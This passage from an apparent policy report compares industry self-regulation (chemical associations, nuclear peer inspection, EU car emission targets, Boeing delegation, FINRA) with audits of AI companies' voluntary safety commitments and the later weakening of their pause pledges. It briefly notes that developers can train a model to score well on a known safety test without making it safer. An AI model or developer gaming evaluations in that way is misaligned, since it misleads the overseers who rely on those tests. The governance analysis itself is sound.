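Now suppose the association expels members that fail to clean up, and cleaning up would cost the dirty company $6 million a year. The dirty company stays out, because even becoming as safe as its rival would save it less than $5 million in expected losses. The clean company may now want to join, because outsiders have a reason to believe that members are clean.

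*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme attracted the more polluting firms, which economists call adverse selection, while another attracted the cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox conjectures that expulsion made the difference, but four programmes are too few to prove it.

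Trade associations have few ways to discipline members other than embarrassing them. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to act together against a rival, generally prevents them from fining one or jointly refusing to deal with it. A member that dislikes a penalty can also resign. The chemical association considered embarrassment its most effective tool, but there was little sign of its effect in members' emissions in the 1990s.

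### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

Embarrassment worked better in the nuclear industry, where stronger pressure backed it. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that sets standards and inspects plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the classic account of the transformation in safety that followed. The title refers to the utilities' motive, which was that each one's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country.

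The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and one or two more on its findings. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry. People loaned for a single inspection could not come from the utility under review. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

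INPO graded every plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. At the dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Utilities had a financial reason to seek good grades as well as a wish to avoid shame, because their mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged lower premiums to plants with good ones. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

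INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. Beginning in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Letters, meetings and further inspections failed to fix them. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut, and when its owner submitted a recovery plan, an INPO panel condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom only once the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart.

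The industry's record improved greatly. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the National Commission reports that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility belonged, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also accused INPO of not being rigorous enough at some plants and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, so customers could not have used them to choose a safer supplier.

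Even INPO's admirers doubt that other industries can copy it. James Ellis, its former head, listed the conditions that make it hard to copy in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). American utilities mostly served separate regions and competed little. They ran nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from an inspector on loan from another company. The same accident had also frightened all of them.

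Oil companies differ on most of these points, but the National Commission still urged them to create a safety institute. The commission insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and also wrote many of its technical standards. Industry representatives had told the commission that these standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that nearly every operator could already reach. The government had adopted many of them as regulations. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

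### Cars: a target with a number

Unlike Responsible Care, European carmakers set a numerical target. In 1998 their trade association promised the European Commission that the new cars its members sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25 percent less than in 1995. The promise was collective, so no single company was responsible for a share of it, and there was no penalty for missing the target.

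Average CO2 emissions from new cars in the EU fell from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, roughly 70 percent of the promised cut. The shortfall was visible in the average years ahead, and in 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate. A 2009 regulation set a limit of 130 grams, which applied in full from 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and fined those that exceeded it. Under the initial scale of fines, a company that sold a million cars at 5 grams over its target would owe €235 million.

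New cars reached the 130-gram average in 2013, two years early. Some of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, because the gap between official results and emissions on the road widened over the same period. A numerical target makes failure easy to see, but it also gives companies a reason to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. AI developers have the same incentive with safety tests, since they can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in use.

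The voluntary target still produced a decade of measurements and a real, if insufficient, reduction. However, the EU could have had a binding limit during those ten years.

### Boeing: checks delegated to the company

In 2011, the National Commission also recommended a model used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA let engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf. The commission called this a good example of government and industry sharing experts, and the safety record seemed to support it. Major airline accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights had grown at least tenfold.

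The FAA had previously appointed and supervised these engineers individually. From 2009 it authorised Boeing to run its own unit, whose members did the FAA's work but reported to Boeing managers. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this system. The aircraft's new flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

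A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, airlines and pilots. It also found that Boeing engineers with delegated authority had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the engineers who responded reported undue pressure. Boeing had a commercial reason to present the software as a minor change, because it was racing to match a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in a simulator.

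Flying became much safer during decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers, so the crashes do not prove that delegation is always unsafe. They do show how much its safety depends on whom the engineers answer to and whether the regulator knows enough to question their work. Congress changed whom they answer to in December 2020, when it gave the FAA power to approve individual members of Boeing's unit and outlawed interference with them. AI developers that evaluate their own models have the same conflict of interest, and there is usually no regulator to receive the results.

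### Stockbrokers: self-regulation required by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers, and AI leaders cite it as a model for a proposed AI standards body. It is a private, non-profit organisation funded mainly by fees from its members. It writes rules for brokerage firms, licenses individual brokers, inspects firms and monitors trading. When it finds misconduct, it can fine or expel a firm and suspend or permanently bar a broker.

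FINRA can do this because it is only partly self-regulatory. Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938, and the law now requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to one. FINRA is the only one, so a firm it expels can no longer do that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from the firms and brokers FINRA punishes. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

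The usual argument for the arrangement is that the industry knows its own business better than a government agency does. This argument is unpersuasive, according to a paper from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and history gives that view some support. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act against dealers who were keeping trading costs artificially high, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. FINRA later admitted that its inspectors had missed chances to uncover the huge fraud run by the financier Bernard Madoff. The SEC missed it too, so adding a second layer of supervision doesn't guarantee that fraud will be caught.

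In 2004 the SEC tried a much looser arrangement, a voluntary programme that let the large investment banks assess their own risks. Four years later, after the collapse of Bear Stearns, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed", as the National Commission recounts. An AI body that modelled its name and industry funding on FINRA's, but had neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor, would be more like the 2004 programme.

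### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when promises to self-regulate led to better conduct at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

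The finding about threats seems to conflict with the economic theory, in which companies restrain themselves because they might otherwise face a strict law. Both may be right if a threat can get a company to make a promise without making it willing to keep it. A company that promises only to make a regulator go away has little reason to keep its promise once the regulator has gone, whereas steady inspection gives it a reason to continue. On this evidence, a White House ceremony followed by little monitoring is a poor way to secure lasting restraint from AI developers, though industrial plants with established pollution rules are a distant comparison.

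### The conditions for success, and how far AI meets them

Andrew King has drawn his own list from years of studying such programmes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he names outside pressure that can discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The cases here support the first more clearly than the second, because outside certification did so little for Responsible Care. Together they suggest six conditions:

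- **Companies share the damage from one another's failures.** Nuclear utilities believed that another meltdown could finish all of them. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but a rival's accident could also send them its customers, and no accident has yet frightened them as Three Mile Island frightened the utilities.
- **Members can open their work to one another.** INPO's inspectors came from other utilities that were hardly competitors. Frontier developers compete fiercely and guard their methods, so this condition mostly fails. Independent inspectors would be easier for them to accept than a rival's staff.
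- **Leaving is expensive.** Brokers need FINRA to stay in business, and utilities needed INPO to keep their insurance. An AI company can decline a voluntary code, as Meta did with Europe's.
- **The rules set results that outsiders can measure.** The carmakers' target did and the chemical code did not. A few AI rules contain numbers, such as xAI's limit on lying, but nobody has an agreed measure of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.
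- **Inspectors have expertise and do not answer to the company they inspect.** INPO paid enough to get the expertise, while Boeing's engineers had it but reported to Boeing. AI is only beginning to build an auditing profession, and developers compete for the same specialists.
- **A regulator can punish companies that ignore their peers.** The NRC did this at Peach Bottom. The European Commission now has such powers over AI, American states have weaker ones, and the US government has almost none.

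Legislation could supply several of the missing conditions by making membership compulsory, paying for expert inspectors and giving a regulator the power to stop a release. It cannot easily make AI developers stop competing, and Ellis listed weaker competition as one of the ways nuclear utilities differ from other industries. But stockbrokers also compete intensely, and FINRA can discipline them because a firm that refuses its rules cannot legally operate as a broker.

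## Audits of whether AI companies keep their promises

King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against federal data on toxic emissions. No comparable public data exist for AI safety, so researchers who audit AI companies rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves. These audits cover the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as well as safety practices more generally.

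### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and scores all 16 companies on each.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
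|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
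| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |

The wording gave companies a lot of leeway. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover products people were already using. The September text applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Both were meant to last until laws covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises.

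Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the White House text named three precautions against this. Wang and colleagues split the promise about model weights into three indicators, one for each precaution. They checked whether each company stores its weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it for their jobs. A company earned a point for each precaution that its public documents showed it taking. Anthropic's documents covered the first two, so it scored 67 percent.

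Other promises were too vague to turn into scoring criteria as easily. Companies had committed to "protecting children", for example, without saying what that involved. Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, using material the companies had released by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 53 percent in one version of the paper and 52 percent in the abstract published with the conference proceedings.

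The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. The paper also gives this average as 23 percent, because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in one place and gives it full marks in another. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. The 92 percent average for marking AI-made content is inflated, because companies that make no sound or images received the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

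### Disclosure is not compliance

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight promises, the one about public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and scored zero on all of them. Companies have the best excuse for silence on security, where details might help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting model weights, so their competitors could probably have disclosed more than they did.

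Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. They did reject some claims. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for rewarding people who report flaws, but never said that its reward programme covered AI systems.

The study cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, because it does not compare their conduct before and after signing, or compare signatories with companies that never signed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had reason to do that anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to what the White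 House wanted. If so, the commitments attracted the better performers first, whereas Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters.

In February 2024, an independent researcher tested companies' conduct directly by looking for channels outsiders could use to report flaws to 15 of the signatories, and sending test reports to see whether anyone dealt with them. Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, while Stability AI scored 1. A company that listed an email address and answered its messages would have scored 17, placing it in the top five. The researcher could find every company's press contact within minutes. The channels may have changed a great deal since, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

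The two audits can still be usefully compared on the promise to reward people who report flaws. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic full marks on that promise, but the two companies had scored 12 and 13 out of 20 in the earlier practical test. Nvidia had a perfect score in that test and a zero from Wang and colleagues. Some of the difference may be due to changes in the ten months between the audits, but most is probably because Wang and colleagues looked for published reward schemes, while the earlier test checked for a working channel for reports.

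### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess a model's risks throughout its life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and hold back models whose risks they could not control, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework setting this out.

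This promise is easier to check than most of the White House ones, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. When the deadline passed, The Midas Project found that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept it (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025).

The clearest running record comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, four more companies had promised to publish a safety framework, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 that had published one. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on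 devices such as phones.

A published framework may not contain everything the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine said when the company would halt a release, and eight said when it would halt development. Only six did all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. So in December 2025, six of the 20 signatories had a public framework containing the core of what they had agreed to in Seoul. Four of those six have since weakened their pause pledges.

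*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Only Anthropic described a role similar to that of an executive in charge of risk.

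Stelling and colleagues admit that their standard is aspirational, and an industry this young could hardly match nuclear power's written safety policies. But they also calculated that a company would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its competitors. A company cannot easily argue that nobody knows how to write the promises needed to reach that score, because competitors have already written them.

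All 12 items the researchers scored are documents, so the scores share the weakness of the White House audit. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

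### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, grading nine companies on 37 indicators that cover their policies, tests, research, lobbying and record of harm. The institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside reviewers. The reviewers graded each company in up to six areas and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

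Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, with 2.66 points out of 4.3. OpenAI had 2.28 points, which the scorecard shows as a C and the accompanying text as a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got higher than a D+ in that area on the scorecard.

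In their White House promises, companies agreed to involve outside experts in testing and to share information about risks. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about risks, but it didn't say which members or what kinds of incident were involved. OpenAI reported that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law now obliges developers to report critical ones within 15 days.

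The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. Its press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes its president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. Another of its projects is a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey, so companies can earn credit for agreeing and cooperating with the institute that grades them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several of the reviewers are known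 for their own concerns about advanced AI.

This affects the grades more than the facts behind them, which the institute publishes with links to its sources. A reviewer who thought superintelligence unlikely would presumably grade companies with no plan for it less harshly. But leaving out existential safety and averaging the other five letter grades still puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the top four places, in the same order.

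Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Mistral lets customers download its models' weights, and argues that they can then build in whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can scrutinise the result. It also sees a risk in a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Its objection to the method has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard to prevent once they have the weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open models, got poor grades too.

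But Mistral got its F mostly for reasons other than openness. It has published no safety framework, although it promised one in Seoul, and it did not answer the survey. It also did badly on safety benchmarks, which test how a model behaves and can be run on both open and closed models. Mistral may have done more than the public can see, since it signed Europe's code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. If so, it could improve its grade by publishing what it has.

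### Where the audits agree and where they differ

The three main audits used evidence from different periods to answer different questions. A dash in the table means the audit did not cover that company.

| | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Text of safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
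| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |

OpenAI's scores of 83 percent and 33 percent are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues measured how close a document came to the practice of mature, dangerous industries. Only the companies' rankings can be compared across columns.

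Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every audit. The auditors also agree that outsiders can verify too little. Stanford University's latest Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) similarly criticises companies for opacity about training data and environmental impact. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because all the auditors read many of the same company documents. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the safety frameworks section of its own index.

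The audits disagree most about Google and Meta. Google is well ahead in the White House audit and the index, but Meta is a point ahead on the text of its framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's document sets out concrete scenarios in which a model could cause a catastrophe and makes more detailed promises about monitoring after release, while Google's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other audits also give credit for published research and test reports, of which Google has more. The framework ranking is more useful to a regulator who wants to hold a company to its word, since that requires explicit promises. The other rankings are more useful to a customer choosing a chatbot, who has more reason to care about what the company does.

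The audits give that customer fair grounds to think that Anthropic and OpenAI explain their safety work better than xAI or Mistral do. They are a poor guide to choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, because the gaps are small and which company is ahead varies by audit. They also cannot establish that any of these companies is safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In its record of the Seoul commitments, the institute says that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice, based on Anthropic's answer to the survey.

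### Whether grading changes conduct

The institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If that works, companies should improve from one edition to the next. Scores are available from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition:

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
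|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Most scores rose during the first year, and OpenAI's rose by a full point. Over the next seven months, Meta's score rose while the other seven companies' scores fell, three of them by less than a tenth of a point. These figures are weak evidence either way. In 2026 the institute added indicators for military use and major safety incidents, and one reviewer joined the panel. Companies may also have gained points in 2025 by disclosing things they were already doing, and new laws in Europe and California gave them a reason to publish more regardless of the grades.

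Participation in the survey is a more direct sign that companies pay attention. Tegmark told Axios that companies showed little or no interest at first, but that the survey now influences their internal discussions. "It shows that they care," he said. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition. In 2026, five of nine answered. xAI stopped responding, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer either. These four were all among the five lowest-ranked companies. Reputational pressure seems to reach mainly the companies that already have a reputation for safety to protect. Answering the survey also takes little effort and counts towards the grade.

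Decisions that demand more of companies are a better test of the grades' influence. On the most important of these, the grades had little visible effect, since all four companies at the top of the index weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them. Companies have made some progress on protecting employees who report dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had made its full whistleblowing policy public. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one as well. The index may have encouraged Anthropic, but OpenAI released its policy only after journalists revealed that its terms for employees severely restricted what they could say about the company.

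## What company rules and joint agreements say, and how they have changed

The pause pledges that four developers later weakened were once the most demanding promises in the industry. The first appeared in September 2023 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety rules. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

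### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A more capable model required a higher level, and Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not reach that level in time. As late as May 2025, after several revisions, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still ruled out training or releasing any model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

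Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now lists what the company will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is fairly modest and includes keeping Anthropic's existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The second is more ambitious and includes some measures that Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitments, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, in force since July, keeps this division, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

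The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's main reason for giving up the pledge. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore acted on a dilemma it expected to face, before any rival had forced the choice on it.

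The second reason comes from Holden Karnofsky, who described the pressure to find that a model lacked dangerous abilities. If admitting a danger triggers a pause, a company has a motive not to admit it. Removing the pause weakens that motive, but it also removes the consequence that made the admission useful to the public.

The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, point out that it always had an escape clause. The 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge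 was binding and did not correct that impression.

Anthropic offered two new kinds of disclosure in exchange. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and some that only its staff use, and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their risks. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. It says the goals are "not hard commitments", but it reports on whether it has met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was to match or beat all the outsiders in its reward programme, and Anthropic judged that it had done so in October, almost three months early. Another goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'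 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic sets these goals and assesses its own progress. It promises a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses a very high threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to demand a review. This makes the rules stricter because the chief executive cannot refuse.

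### The clauses that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy still commits the company to delaying a model, but only in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
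| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several developers are close together and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

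The last row, which covers cases where none of the listed situations applies, does not appear in Anthropic's appendix. These cases worry people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

A promise to be careful if rivals are careful is sensible, and more credible than a promise to be careful even if it means losing to them. In the example of Alder and Birch, two such promises could support each other if each company could see what the other was doing. The difficulty is that Anthropic wants strong evidence about all relevant competitors, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. One secretive developer could be enough to release it from the second commitment.

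These clauses may soon matter because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. Whether this makes any existing model "highly capable" is open to interpretation, and under the policy the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer makes such judgements.

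### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta qualified their pledges

Anthropic was the last of the four companies to make its dependence on competitors this prominent. The other three had put conditions in their frameworks by early 2025.

| Developer | First pledge | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release no model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing any rated "critical" | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
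| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if a model nears a dangerous ability before safeguards are ready | February 2025: may adopt its safeguards only if other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if it cannot reduce the risk | In the pledge from the start, through the word "uniquely" |

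OpenAI's condition has the most safeguards. OpenAI said that before lowering its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also said it would stay more protective than the rival. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking mass persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved it to its ordinary usage rules.

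Google reasoned that some precautions, such as very strong security for model weights, do society little good if a thief can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. Google's first pledge was looser than Anthropic's because it allowed Google to take other precautions instead of stopping.

Meta's promise to stop was narrow in a different way. It covered only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning one that people could not cause with what is already available. If a rival had already released a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, Meta's next model could have the same ability without being unique, and the promise would not clearly apply. Meta has since weakened the pledge further.

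OpenAI changed its rules again in November 2026, after a year in which it twice paused some of its training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

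A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why a problem is absent or under control. Anthropic's "strong argument" works in much the same way. In an ordinary test, a model passes if nobody finds a problem, which may only mean that the test was poor. Safety cases come from older dangerous industries. In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil platform cannot start work until the safety regulator accepts its safety case, but OpenAI does not need any American regulator to accept its own.

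The shift from fixed thresholds to safety cases also makes promises harder to check from outside. OpenAI's 2023 pledge set a threshold that a model could be seen to cross, even if OpenAI did the scoring. A safety case is an argument, so deciding whether it is strong enough takes judgement, and readers who cannot see the evidence would find it hard to dispute. Safety cases could be better engineering, but they could also make it easier for a company to break its word without being caught.

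### Whether the goalposts moved

Critics say that these companies made promises that were easy to keep at the time and changed them once keeping them became hard. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so competition was no surprise. A pledge to pause is useful only when a company would rather carry on, so a pledge that lapses because others are racing fails in the conditions it was written for.

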